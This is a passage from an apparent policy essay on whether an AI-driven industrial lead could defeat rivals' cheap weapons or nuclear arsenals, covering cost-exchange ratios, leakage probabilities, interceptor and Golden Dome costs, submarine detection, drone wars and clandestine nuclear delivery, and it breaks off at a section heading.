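Nitze also had in mind two superpowers that could each afford a long arms race. Against a much poorer rival, a defence that fails his test may still work, because the rival runs out of money first. If the defence costs ten times as much as the weapon, a leader with 15 times the rival's budget could spend two thirds of its own budget and match a rival that put everything into the weapon. The remaining third would be five times the rival's entire budget. In practice the rival also needs an army, a navy and a police force. If it put a tenth of its budget into the weapon,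 the leader would need less than 7% of its own to keep up.

If stopping a weapon costs 100 times as much as making it, however, a leader with fifteen times the rival's budget could neutralise weapons worth only 15% of that budget, even if it bought nothing else. An industrial explosion would raise that limit. If the leader's output doubled twice more while the rival's stayed the same, its lead would grow from fifteenfold to sixtyfold.

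Economic size is only a rough guide to these budgets, because a country that feels threatened spends a larger share of its output on its armed forces. If a trailing power spent 10% of its output this way and a leader with 15 times its economy spent 3%, the leader's military budget would be only 4.5 times as large. The trailing power would then be able to defeat the leader's defences if stopping a weapon cost ten times as much as building one. A democracy that felt safe might be slow to respond, although it would presumably spend more once the threat was obvious.

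The ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. A $10 million interceptor is worth buying if it saves a city from a $1 million missile. An unfavourable ratio matters because it can exhaust the defender's resources over many exchanges. If the trailing power has a small deterrent and never enlarges it, exhaustion matters less than whether the defence works at all.

### Why perfection is hard

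The *leakage rate* is the share of attacking weapons that get through a defence. If each weapon has a probability p of getting through, the defence stops it with probability 1 − p. The chance of stopping all n weapons is then 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one arrives is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A defence that stops each weapon 99% of the time would probably still let through at least one of 100. If each interception is independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

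| Leakage rate | 10 weapons | 100 weapons | 500 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Against 100 weapons, the leader would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each one to keep the risk that any gets through below one in ten, and about a 99.99% chance to keep it below one in a hundred. A government would need thousands of realistic tests to tell these two rates apart, so none could be confident that it had reached either.

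By this formula, a trailing power with only a few weapons is in a weaker position. Three weapons facing a 1% leakage rate have a 3% chance of getting at least one through, which is a weak threat. At a 50% leakage rate, the chance rises to nearly 88%. A small hidden arsenal therefore has to rely on a route that the leader guards badly, because it lacks the numbers that a large arsenal can rely on.

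One weapon getting through may also be too few to deter some leaders. If 100 weapons each have a 1% chance of getting through, there is a 26% chance that two or more do, but only about a 1 in 300 chance that five or more do. These odds would deter a leader who considers the loss of one city unacceptable, but one who takes the "damage limitation" view might consider the same defence good enough.

All these figures depend on the assumption that the weapons succeed or fail independently. But real defences have shared weaknesses. A software fault might disable every radar at once, or one type of decoy might work against every interceptor. For the same average leakage rate, shared weaknesses make it less likely that any weapon gets through but more likely that all of them do. If a defence stops every weapon 99% of the time and none the other 1%, its average leakage rate is still 1%. The chance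 that at least one of 100 weapons arrives falls from 63% to 1%, but in that 1% of cases all 100 arrive.

A defender's successes can be linked in the same way. Investigators who find one hidden weapon may learn how to find the others, which are then less likely to stay hidden than the first was. A large attack can have the opposite effect, because a defence that easily handles ten missiles may run out of interceptors when 500 arrive together. The leakage rate then rises with the size of the attack, and the formula understates the danger. Spreading an attack over several routes makes the failures more nearly independent, which is one reason to assess the routes together as well as separately.

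A rich defender can reduce leakage by firing several interceptors at each missile. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress in which the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q the chance that a missile which gets through hits its target. Take P as 70%, Q as 100% and 100 attacking missiles. With two interceptors for each missile, nine get through on average. With four, fewer than one does, and with six the average falls to 0.07.

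The leader could use its wealth to fire several interceptors at each missile, which would cut the leakage rate very steeply but multiply the cost. Pimpale's tenfold cost ratio holds only if the defender fires once. Six shots raise the ratio to 60, far beyond a fifteenfold lead. At the price of $100,000 that he thinks AI might make possible, six interceptors would cost $600,000, still less than the $1 million missile. His argument can therefore still hold when several shots are needed, provided that the price falls that far and the interceptors don't all miss for the same reason.

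### When both sides spend more

An industrial explosion could raise output in the trailing power as well as in the leader. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance between offence and defence often shifts even when both sides double their forces. In their models, growth on both sides helps the attacker while forces are small and the defender once they are large.

Their model of a ground invasion has a border with a number of points where an attack could come. The defender does not know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but only so many troops can usefully crowd into one place. In their main example there are ten points, the most that either side can put at one point is one unit, and attackers need more than a two-to-one advantage to break through. Their formula gives these results for armies of equal size:

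| Size of each army | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

When each army has two units, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points. The defender has 0.2 units at every point, which cancels 0.4 units of attackers, so 0.6 units break through at each of the two points. When each army has five units, the defender has 0.5 units at every point. That cancels one full unit, the most the attacker can send to any one point, so no attackers break through.

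The numbers are artificial, but a much more complex model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, produced the same rise and fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the pattern with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, so German troops had to guard many stretches of coast and were outnumbered on the chosen beaches. With far more troops on both sides, Germany might have defended every plausible beach properly. The Allies could not have used all their extra men, because Sword Beach was already congested.

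The same thing happens in their model of software flaws. If a program has ten flaws and attackers and defenders each find five at random, the attackers will know of 2.5, on average, that the defenders have missed. If both find all ten, the defenders have missed none.

The last row of the invasion table shows that once the defender has half a unit at every point, an attacker with ten or a hundred units does no better than one with five. The cost-exchange ratio for any further attacking dollar falls to zero. This matters for an industrial lead because a leader that could bring its defences to that condition, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation, would have permanently defeated the cheap weapon. It could do so without waiting for its rival to grow.

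Saturation requires a limited number of places to defend and a defence that nearly always works where it is fully in place. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can meet these conditions. To block every path to a ship, a defender would have to fill the air with interceptors, which would get in each other's way and might destroy one another. Without saturation, the defender must keep adding interceptors as the attacker adds missiles. In their formula, doubling the numbers on both sides doubles the expected hits. Drones are more promising for defence because they can hover in a fixed area, coordinate closely and attack several intruders in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms would eventually favour defence. They left attacks with pathogens for later work.

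The conclusions of *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) hold best for quantitative change, which the paper distinguishes from qualitative change, following Samuel Huntington. The first dreadnought battleship was a new kind of force. When Britain and Germany raced to build more dreadnoughts, they were expanding an existing kind, and the effects were easier to foresee. An industrial explosion would certainly expand existing forces vastly, but if AI also speeds up research, new kinds of weapon would keep arriving before either side had built enough of the old ones to reach saturation.

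The models count a defence as successful when the total harm is close to zero. Nuclear deterrence sets a stricter standard. A defence can keep harm close to zero even if a few soldiers from a large army slip across the border, but not if one warhead hits a city.

### Know-how and factories

The balance between attack and defence can also shift when one becomes cheaper faster than the other. *AI and Cheap Weapons* separates weapons whose cost lies mainly in technical expertise from those whose cost lies mainly in materials and industrial plant. Biological weapons and cyberweapons belong to the first group. The essay's example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but failed in its attempts at biological weapons because its members understood too little about them. Nuclear weapons belong to the second group because, even with good advice, a builder must still enrich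 uranium and run large industrial works.

An AI adviser could lower the price of weapons that depend mainly on knowledge much further than the price of weapons that depend on industrial plant. This matters in a contest between unequal powers because an industrial lead is mostly an advantage in plant. It lets the leader build more missiles, submarines and interceptors than its rival, but counts for less against a weapon that needs only a small team and good knowledge. The leader would also have better AI, but the trailing power does not need the best AI if an older system is already capable enough. Past some point, extra skill in designing such a weapon would add little to the threat.

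Defences also differ in whether they depend mainly on knowledge or on physical production. A software patch, once written, costs almost nothing to copy, but filters, protective equipment and detectors at thousands of sites need factories to make them and people to install them. If AI makes a knowledge-based attack cheaper years before robots make the manufacturing and installation of defences cheaper, the trailing power would have a temporary advantage even while the leader's economy grew much faster. The order in which these capabilities arrive could matter as much as their final cost. The distinction between knowledge and production matters less for an established nuclear power, which already has its warheads.

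Armed drones fall between the two groups. Their guidance software is easy to copy, but each drone in a swarm needs its own airframe. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that the software is within reach of countries far behind in AI. They report that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for recognising radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. They argue that controls on advanced chips restrict access only to the most demanding kinds of AI, not to specialised systems like these.

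This is good evidence that a trailing power could keep up in one narrow but useful skill, recognising and following a target. It is much weaker evidence about weapons whose design requires original research, where larger models may well matter more. An industrial lead would also still affect how many drones each side could build.

### Drones and interceptors in recent wars

The only recent figures on the cost of stopping large numbers of cheap weapons come from conventional wars. Common estimates for the long-range Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukraine range from about $20,000 to $50,000 each. The newest interceptors for the American Patriot system cost around $4 million each. A defender that fired one at every drone would spend 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker, and would run out of money first even with a budget fifteen times as large.

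Ukraine avoids this where it can, relying instead on guns, jamming and, more recently, small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. A $3,000 interceptor costs less than a tenth as much as a $35,000 drone, so the defender would spend less than the attacker even with several misses for every hit. Ukraine shifted the cost-exchange ratio in its favour without an overwhelming industry or a lead in AI. The ratio in one year of a war can therefore be a bad guide to the next, and the change need not favour the side with the cheap weapon.

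Ballistic missiles are harder to stop, and the stock of interceptors can matter more than their price. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the United States reportedly fired 100 to 150 interceptors from its THAAD missile-defence system, perhaps a quarter of its stock. At about $13 million each, they cost less than $2 billion, which the American defence budget could easily absorb. But the United States was then buying only about a dozen a year, so replacing them at that pace would have taken around a decade. Production of Patriot interceptors was higher, at roughly 600 a year, and in January 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed with the Pentagon to raise it to 2,000 a year over seven years. An automated economy would remove this kind of shortage, so present stocks are a poor guide to how many interceptors a future leader in AI could hold.

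Leakage rates in the same war varied widely by weapon. By Israel's count, only one of more than 1,000 Iranian drones struck a populated place, while more than 30 of about 550 ballistic missiles did. Distance, allies and a skilled air force helped Israel. Ukraine had fewer of these advantages in the campaign against its power stations, where, according to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, drones knocked out a third of the electricity grid in a week even though only 20% of them survived. Israel withstood the missiles that got through because they carried conventional explosives, but a defence of the same quality would have failed completely against nuclear warheads.

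Several scholars doubt that cheap drones have overturned the older advantages of skill and good equipment. Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in 2022 that drones in the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh did best against forces with weak air defences and poor discipline in hiding. Biddle made a related argument about Ukraine in 2023. He noted that armies had suffered heavy tank losses before, and that Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year. In his view, what mattered was how well troops used cover, spread out and combined their different arms. Similar doubts arose after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when closer study soon called into question early analyses suggesting that $20,000 missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks obsolete.

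Since then drones have become far more important in Ukraine, and by 2025 common estimates attributed most casualties at the front to them. Biddle's claim of continuity therefore looks harder to defend than it did in 2023. But the front has moved slowly, and cheap drones have mostly helped whoever is holding ground by making it more dangerous for either army to advance. Even if drones have not changed who wins battles, they let a poorer state hit power stations and airfields far behind the front, as it must be able to do to deter an attack.

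The most striking example is Operation Spider's Web. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service used drones launched from trucks deep inside Russia to attack bases for long-range bombers, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took more than a year and a half to prepare. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. American officials estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and about ten of those destroyed. Russia admitted that some aircraft had caught fire, and a deputy foreign minister later said they were damaged and would be repaired.

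Even on the lower American estimate, the drones cost far less than the damage they did. At $10,000 each, a high estimate, the whole batch would have cost $1.2 million, a small fraction of the value of one bomber. Russia no longer builds the main types it lost, so it could not quickly buy replacements at any price. But the drones were probably the cheapest part of the operation, which also required agents, planning and patience.

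The raid's low cost relative to the damage it did is also a poor guide to the cost-exchange ratio, which depends on the cost of preventing the raid. Russia could have afforded shelters and guns around a few dozen airfields, but not checks on every truck in the country. Protecting the targets is cheaper when there are few of them, but this would help much less if the country leading in AI had hundreds of cities to protect.

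The raid also did not deter Russia, which launched very large air attacks on Ukraine within days. Ukraine had to keep the operation secret for the drones to reach the airfields, so Russia had no threat to weigh beforehand.

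## Could an AI leader disarm or block an established nuclear arsenal?

A great power that can already launch nuclear missiles from silos, trucks and submarines has little reason to smuggle a bomb into a port. Rivals know that its missiles exist, and its government controls them. Hidden bombs and pathogens matter only if an AI leader can make those missiles unreliable.

The trailing power would begin with many warheads. By common estimates, Russia has about 4,300 in its military stockpile and the United States about 3,700, and each keeps around 1,700 on missiles and at bomber bases. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) cites Pentagon estimates that China's force grew from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 in 2025 and may reach 1,000 by 2030. North Korea has perhaps 50. New START, the treaty that limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each,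 expired in February 2026. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear arms since then.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours three ways to overcome such an arsenal. A leader could destroy the weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot the missiles down. A real attempt would combine them. If a strike destroys a share s of N warheads, and missile defence stops a share d of the rest, the average number that arrive is

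N × (1 − s) × (1 − d)

| Strike destroys | Defence stops | Arrive, of 50 | Arrive, of 600 | Arrive, of 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 2.5 | 30 | 85 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The middle row assumes capabilities far beyond any country's today, and three warheads would still get through from an arsenal the size of China's. An arsenal like North Korea's would be vulnerable to a much less capable attacker. The averages also don't show how unevenly the weapons are distributed. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a strike that missed a single boat could leave far more warheads than the average suggests.

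### Finding and destroying the weapons

Silos can't move, so they depend on thick concrete and on enemy missiles being inaccurate, and missiles have become much more accurate. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that an American land-based missile had a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74% chance three decades later. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9% to 80%. Two submarine-launched warheads would destroy a silo 96% of the time if their failures were independent. Better accuracy also lets smaller warheads destroy a silo. Pimpale draws on Lieber and Press to suggest that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral objection to launching one.

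Most of this improvement happened without AI. The owner of the silos could also fire its missiles before the attacking warheads land. China, Russia and the United States all have satellites and radars that detect launches, and policies that permit firing on warning. Pimpale doubts that they could do so in time, because he estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast would arrive within ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and respond. But an attacker that relied on this delay would risk losing its cities if the other government responded faster.

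Submarines are harder to find because radar hardly penetrates seawater and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater. In the optimistic case for AI that Winter-Levy presents, software could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites, which may pick up the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Fleets of underwater drones could then follow each boat.

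Physics limits all of these methods. Pimpale reports that laser satellites can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, but only under clear skies, and that neither laser nor radar satellites can detect one beneath sea ice. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from twice as far away takes an instrument eight times as sensitive. He mentions a Chinese magnetic detector with a claimed range of 6 kilometres. At that range, each detector would cover about 113 square kilometres, so covering the world's oceans would take more than three million of them.

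The leader might not need to search every ocean. American submarines patrol the deep ocean, but Russia and China keep theirs mostly in "bastions", nearby waters their navies can guard. The South China Sea is about a hundredth of the world's ocean, and covering it would take around 31,000 of the same detectors. An automated economy could certainly build that many underwater drones, but it would have to keep them working while the Chinese navy hunted them. The estimate also assumes a detection range of 6 kilometres, which is probably a best case.

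American forces have come close to doing this before. Between the 1960s and 1980s they tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because the boats were noisy and partly because many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet from the mid-1980s who was confident he could seriously damage the Soviet submarine force at very short notice. Winter-Levy agrees the advantage was real, but says it never enabled the United States to disarm the Soviet Union.

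Tom Stefanick examined the emerging methods in depth in a 2025 paper that Winter-Levy and Pimpale both cite. He concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years, with new technology helping submarines hide more than it helps rivals find them. Pimpale replies that AI could put one side many years ahead of the other. He thinks a leader could find nearly all of a rival's submarines within two to four years if AI removes the delays in designing and deploying sensors, while a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even with AI doing most of the engineering. This is a fair reply about submarine design, but it is weaker against responses that don't require a new class of submarine, such as sailing deeper and slower, jamming sensors, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

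AI is better suited to finding missile trucks. American agencies probably collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which supplies pictures for training the software. The attacker could bombard the whole area a truck might have reached, so it would not need an exact location. If a truck travels at 60 kilometres an hour and the attacker takes 30 minutes to act on a sighting, that area is about 2,800 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to five minutes shrinks it to under 80. But the area also grows with the square of the truck's speed, so a truck moving twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Tunnels and decoys also make the search harder.

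Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because the missile trucks are then in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. That assumption fits an industrial lead badly, because a rival that had watched the leader pull ahead for years would have good reason to keep its trucks on the road and more submarines at sea, despite the cost. In 2006, Lieber and Press also assumed peacetime conditions when they modeled a surprise attack on Russia. By Pimpale's account, their plan needed 2,890 warheads for 799 targets. That is well over the number the United States now deploys, although more accurate weapons would reduce the number needed.

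A leader would also have to act on a plan that nobody could rehearse. Lalwani asked what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's weapons with complete certainty. To believe it, the president would have to be equally sure that China had not deceived the system, and she cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could also improve military deception. American history gives her doubts some support. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union in the 1940s. In 1983 a secret government study found that a new missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, but the United States did not attack. A government that expected permanent supremacy as its reward might be bolder, but it would still be gambling on an unrehearsed plan.

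### Cutting off the order to launch

A leader that couldn't find every weapon might try to stop launch orders from reaching them by exploiting flaws in the command network's software. AI has made more progress in finding software flaws than in undersea sensing, because the work can be done entirely on a computer. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. Much of the software in nuclear command networks is old and almost certainly has flaws.

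The networks are also varied and well guarded. The American one consists of more than 150 systems, many with no connection to the internet, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons are not networked and can run on technology familiar to engineers of the 1950s, so an intruder has to attack the channels that carry the orders. To use a flaw on a chosen day, an attacker must keep its access until then, and a target that discovered the intrusion earlier could take it for the start of a war. The attacker also can't test the attack on the real network, and the accuracy of any model depends on the intelligence used to build it.

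Killing a nuclear-armed country's leaders would delay retaliation more than prevent it. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, with instructions for a commander who concludes that the country has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is meant to allow retaliation even if the leadership is killed. Winter-Levy describes it as a design for automatic retaliation, while Pimpale thinks it only passes authority to officers in a bunker, because Soviet planners considered full automation and judged the risk of accident too great.

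Pimpale accepts this and treats command attacks as a way to gain time. He guesses that destroying a government would delay its response by about ten minutes, and adds that it would leave nobody with the authority to surrender. Ten minutes could be decisive against silos but makes little difference against submarines that can stay hidden for months, so the delay helps only a leader that can already find the submarines.

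*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a scholarly roundtable, gives another possible reason a leader might be tempted to launch a non-nuclear attack on these networks. The leader might expect its rival to hesitate before responding with nuclear weapons, even if much of the rival's arsenal no longer worked. The paper also describes how a government could mistake a strike on its ordinary communications for an attempt to disarm it, because many satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

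### Shooting down the missiles that remain

The United States has 44 interceptors for defending its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. If the United States fired four at every incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles and would stop each one about 96% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 11 got through would still be more than one in three, assuming that the misses were independent and that the missiles carried no decoys.

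Decoys are the main difficulty for interceptors that meet warheads in space, because a light decoy can look and move like a warhead and costs much less than an interceptor. Machine learning might distinguish decoys from warheads if it were trained on good data, but the rival controls most of that data and could corrupt it by staging misleading missile tests.

President Trump's Golden Dome programme, which he ordered in January 2025, is meant to avoid the problem by hitting missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release warheads or decoys. The interceptors would wait in low orbit, where they would circle the Earth continuously, so most would be too far from any given launch to reach the missile. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates how many a defence would need. An interceptor's range is its speed multiplied by the time available,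 which is the missile's burn time minus the delay before the interceptor fires. The area it covers grows with the square of that range, so small changes in the time available have a large effect on coverage.

The table applies this reasoning to missiles all launched from one place and an interceptor that travels at 4 kilometres a second after a 45-second delay. The last missile listed is hypothetical.

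| Missile | Burn time | Interceptor's reach | Satellites needed, compared with the SS-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian SS-18 (liquid fuel) | about 255 seconds | 840 km | 1 |
| Russian Topol (solid fuel) | 186 seconds | 564 km | 2.2 |
| Fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 220 km | about 15 |

In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that a system of this kind would pass Nitze's test of being cost-effective at the margin. They allowed 600 seconds for an SS-18 to launch and release its warheads. By the same reasoning, that requires only a seventh as many satellites as the missile's true burn time would. Another physicist, Richard Garwin, replied the same year that the Soviet Union could build missiles with a 100-second burn if it accepted a smaller payload. A rival could do the same today, and the leader would then need many times more satellites.

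AI could help by shortening the delay before interceptors are fired. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of satellites needed by about a third against the Topol and by more than half against the fast-burning missile. But 15 seconds leaves no time for a person to decide whether to fire, and Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch.

In the latest official estimate, from May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the cost of a national missile defence that would fit Trump's order at $1.191 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that interceptors in orbit account for more than 60% of the total. Keeping 7,800 of them there, at $22 million each, would allow the United States to engage just ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. Air resistance would bring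 each satellite down after about five years, so the country would have to buy roughly 30,000 over the period. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they already have. Its assessment may still be too favourable to the defence, since Stein and colleagues infer that it assumed a delay of only about 15 seconds.

The Pentagon has not published its design for Golden Dome, so CBO estimated the cost of what it called "one illustrative approach", as quoted in PBS News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The administration's figure is about $185 billion, which seems to cover a shorter period and perhaps a smaller system. The Space Force has awarded $3.2 billion to 12 companies for work on orbiting interceptors and wants to demonstrate one by 2028. But General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told Congress in April 2026 that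 high costs might keep the interceptors out of the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

Independent physicists have been sceptical for longer. In 2003 the American Physical Society studied attacks on missiles during launch and expected clouds to hide a missile until it reached an altitude of 7 kilometres, which is the source of the 45-second delay for solid-fuel missiles. It also found that interceptors much faster than 5 kilometres a second would be very heavy. In a later study, published in 2022 and updated in 2025, the Society considered only attacks on the scale that North Korea could manage, and expected many of the hard problems to remain unsolved for 15 years or more.

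### Would AI make it cheap enough?

Pimpale expects AI to cut the leader's hardware costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but in his example of a reversed cost-exchange ratio, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. After a tenfold cut, the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile it is meant to stop, so the defender would have no cost advantage.

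The illustration also matches one interceptor with one missile. The ratio is much worse for interceptors in orbit, because CBO's design has 390 satellites in space for each one within reach of a launch site. If the constellation grows in proportion to the number of missiles, taking two shots at one more missile would require about 780 more satellites, at a cost of $17 billion. The missile also costs more than in Pimpale's example. The US Air Force expects its new Sentinel to cost well over $100 million each, though a Russian or Chinese missile may be cheaper. At Sentinel's price, the defender would spend something like a hundred times as much as the attacker. A true tenfold saving would reduce this to about ten to one, which a leader with 15 times Russia's economy could afford but one with an economy equal to China's could not. The ratio is worst for the defender when missiles leave together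 from one area. If the launch sites are far apart, the same constellation can cover several of them.

Pimpale proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At CBO's price, they would cost $2.2 trillion every five years. With the tenfold saving, they would cost $44 billion a year, less than 5% of the $961 billion that CBO's *Defense and National Security* gives for the Pentagon's 2026 budget request. If the saving is real, this supports his claim that a superpower could pay for such a system. By CBO's ratio of satellites to shots, the system could engage roughly 130 missiles at once from one area. It would not stop a full Russian attack, but it might stop the missiles that survived a successful first strike, which is the role he proposes for it.

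The tenfold saving is therefore critical, but there is little evidence for it. As the opening section explained, the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly imply a two- or threefold saving if AI eliminated all their research and overheads. Both rocket companies are also young and still developing their main products, so research probably takes a larger share of their spending than it would at a manufacturer in full production.

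For the rest, Pimpale relies on cheaper components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. This is a good argument for satellites built by the dozen, but in an order for 100,000 interceptors, the design cost of each would already be tiny, so AI that did the design work for free would save little more. The remaining costs would be materials, machining and assembly, where his forecast assumes no progress in robots. Mass production should lower the price, but a rival that builds missiles in quantity gets the same benefit.

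His argument about the paperwork in defence contracting is stronger. Military products need more documentation than civilian ones, and the staff who write it need security clearances, which raises their wages. An AI system would need to be cleared only once.

Testing takes time as well as money. If experiments and construction take up a third of a programme's time, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the programme only three times as fast. Pimpale acknowledges this, and he considers the mass production of sensor satellites a bigger uncertainty than the science, because much manufacturing know-how has never been written down.

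Lastly, the leader must be the only one whose costs fall. Pimpale puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. If China could cut its costs tenfold within a year or so of the United States, its missiles would become cheaper along with the American interceptors, and the ratio between their costs would return to where it started. Russia, which has the most warheads, is more exposed, since he expects its armed forces to rely on freely available models several years behind the best.

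### Two to five years

Pimpale estimates that a country could break out, or become able to disarm its rivals, within two to five years of gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He describes his analysis as qualitative, because governments keep much of the necessary information secret, so the figure is a judgement. It is consistent with his estimates for individual parts of the task, such as two to four years for exposing submarines and at least one or two for new satellites. It also depends on his expectation that the leader would answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next. He doesn't specify how large a lead would be sufficient.

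Pimpale's estimate of two to five years looks short for the amount of building involved. SpaceX, by far the fastest builder of satellites, took six or seven years to put 10,000 Starlink satellites into orbit. Pimpale's constellation would have ten times as many and need 20,000 replacements every year. An industrial explosion might make this possible, but his forecast does not include one. If the robots needed for that explosion had to be built first, the two to five years would start later.

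China's recent record suggests what a rival could do with the time. It added almost 400 warheads in five years, without an AI-driven economy and without facing a threat as severe as this one. Pimpale replies that a race in numbers favours whoever builds more cheaply, and that each new silo could cost the rival more than the leader would spend to defeat it. But CBO's prices suggest that the leader would spend far more than the rival if it tried to shoot the missiles down from orbit, even if those prices fell tenfold. Pimpale's argument is more convincing when the leader targets the silos themselves, because a fixed silo may be cheaper to destroy than to build.

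A leader's chances also depend on what the rival can see. Large new defences would be visible, but Winter-Levy thinks a sudden improvement in software that searches existing images and signals might stay secret. A rival that didn't know its trucks had become easy to find would have no reason to move them. Pimpale suggests a leader could disguise some new sensors as commercial satellites, though he doubts the secret would keep. A leader that relied on secret improvements would still lack the shield it needs against the missiles it fails to destroy. A sudden breakthrough is therefore most dangerous for a state with few weapons, because a strike on it might succeed without a shield.

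### What a frightened rival might do

Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether general AI would be able to disable nuclear arsenals. They warn against both underrating the technology and assuming it could do anything. They are more confident that a state which feared losing its arsenal would take dangerous steps to keep it. It could let lower-ranking commanders order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless leaders regularly tell it not to. It could also threaten to set off a large stockpile on its own remote territory and ruin the world's climate. Interceptors could not prevent this, because the weapons would not have to be launched. But the threat would be very hard to believe, since the state that carried it out would be among the first to suffer.

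Firing on warning is a more likely choice, and China and Russia already seem to be moving towards it. This protects silos from accurate warheads but makes false alarms far more dangerous. Pimpale writes that in 1980 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call in the night about hundreds of incoming missiles. He was a minute away from telephoning the president when a second caller said there were none. An AI leader that made its rival rely on such warnings would increase its own risk of being attacked by mistake, even though a deliberate attack would become less likely.

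The rival could also turn to weapons that do not travel through space. Winter-Levy's example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that can supposedly cross thousands of miles of ocean. A state that was falling behind might struggle to maintain the large naval programme that Poseidon needs. Sending a warhead as ordinary freight would take far fewer resources.

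## Nuclear devices hidden in shipping containers

The idea of bringing a nuclear weapon into an enemy's port by ship is older than the weapon itself. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. The letter suggested that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, but that a boat could carry one into a port and destroy the whole harbour. Aircraft and missiles later proved able to carry nuclear weapons, so the sea route became an alternative. Using it is a form of *clandestine delivery*, which means bringing a weapon to its target covertly instead of by missile or aircraft. A report on the website OODA Loop finds that American concern about clandestine nuclear attack has been only sporadic since the 1950s.

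J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs. Soon after the war, according to Time's *Terribly More Terrible*, he told senators that atomic weapons would be "very cheap" in 10 or 20 years, and that they had perhaps weakened the United States because its industry was so concentrated. At a closed congressional hearing in 1946, he agreed that three or four men could smuggle the parts of a bomb into New York and blow up the city. When a senator asked how anyone would detect a bomb in a crate, he answered, "With a screwdriver." According to an article on Kai Bird's website (2014), he later persuaded the Atomic Energy Commission to write a study of the danger, which became known as the "Screwdriver Report" and was still secret in 2014.

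### Why Washington thought Moscow would not try it

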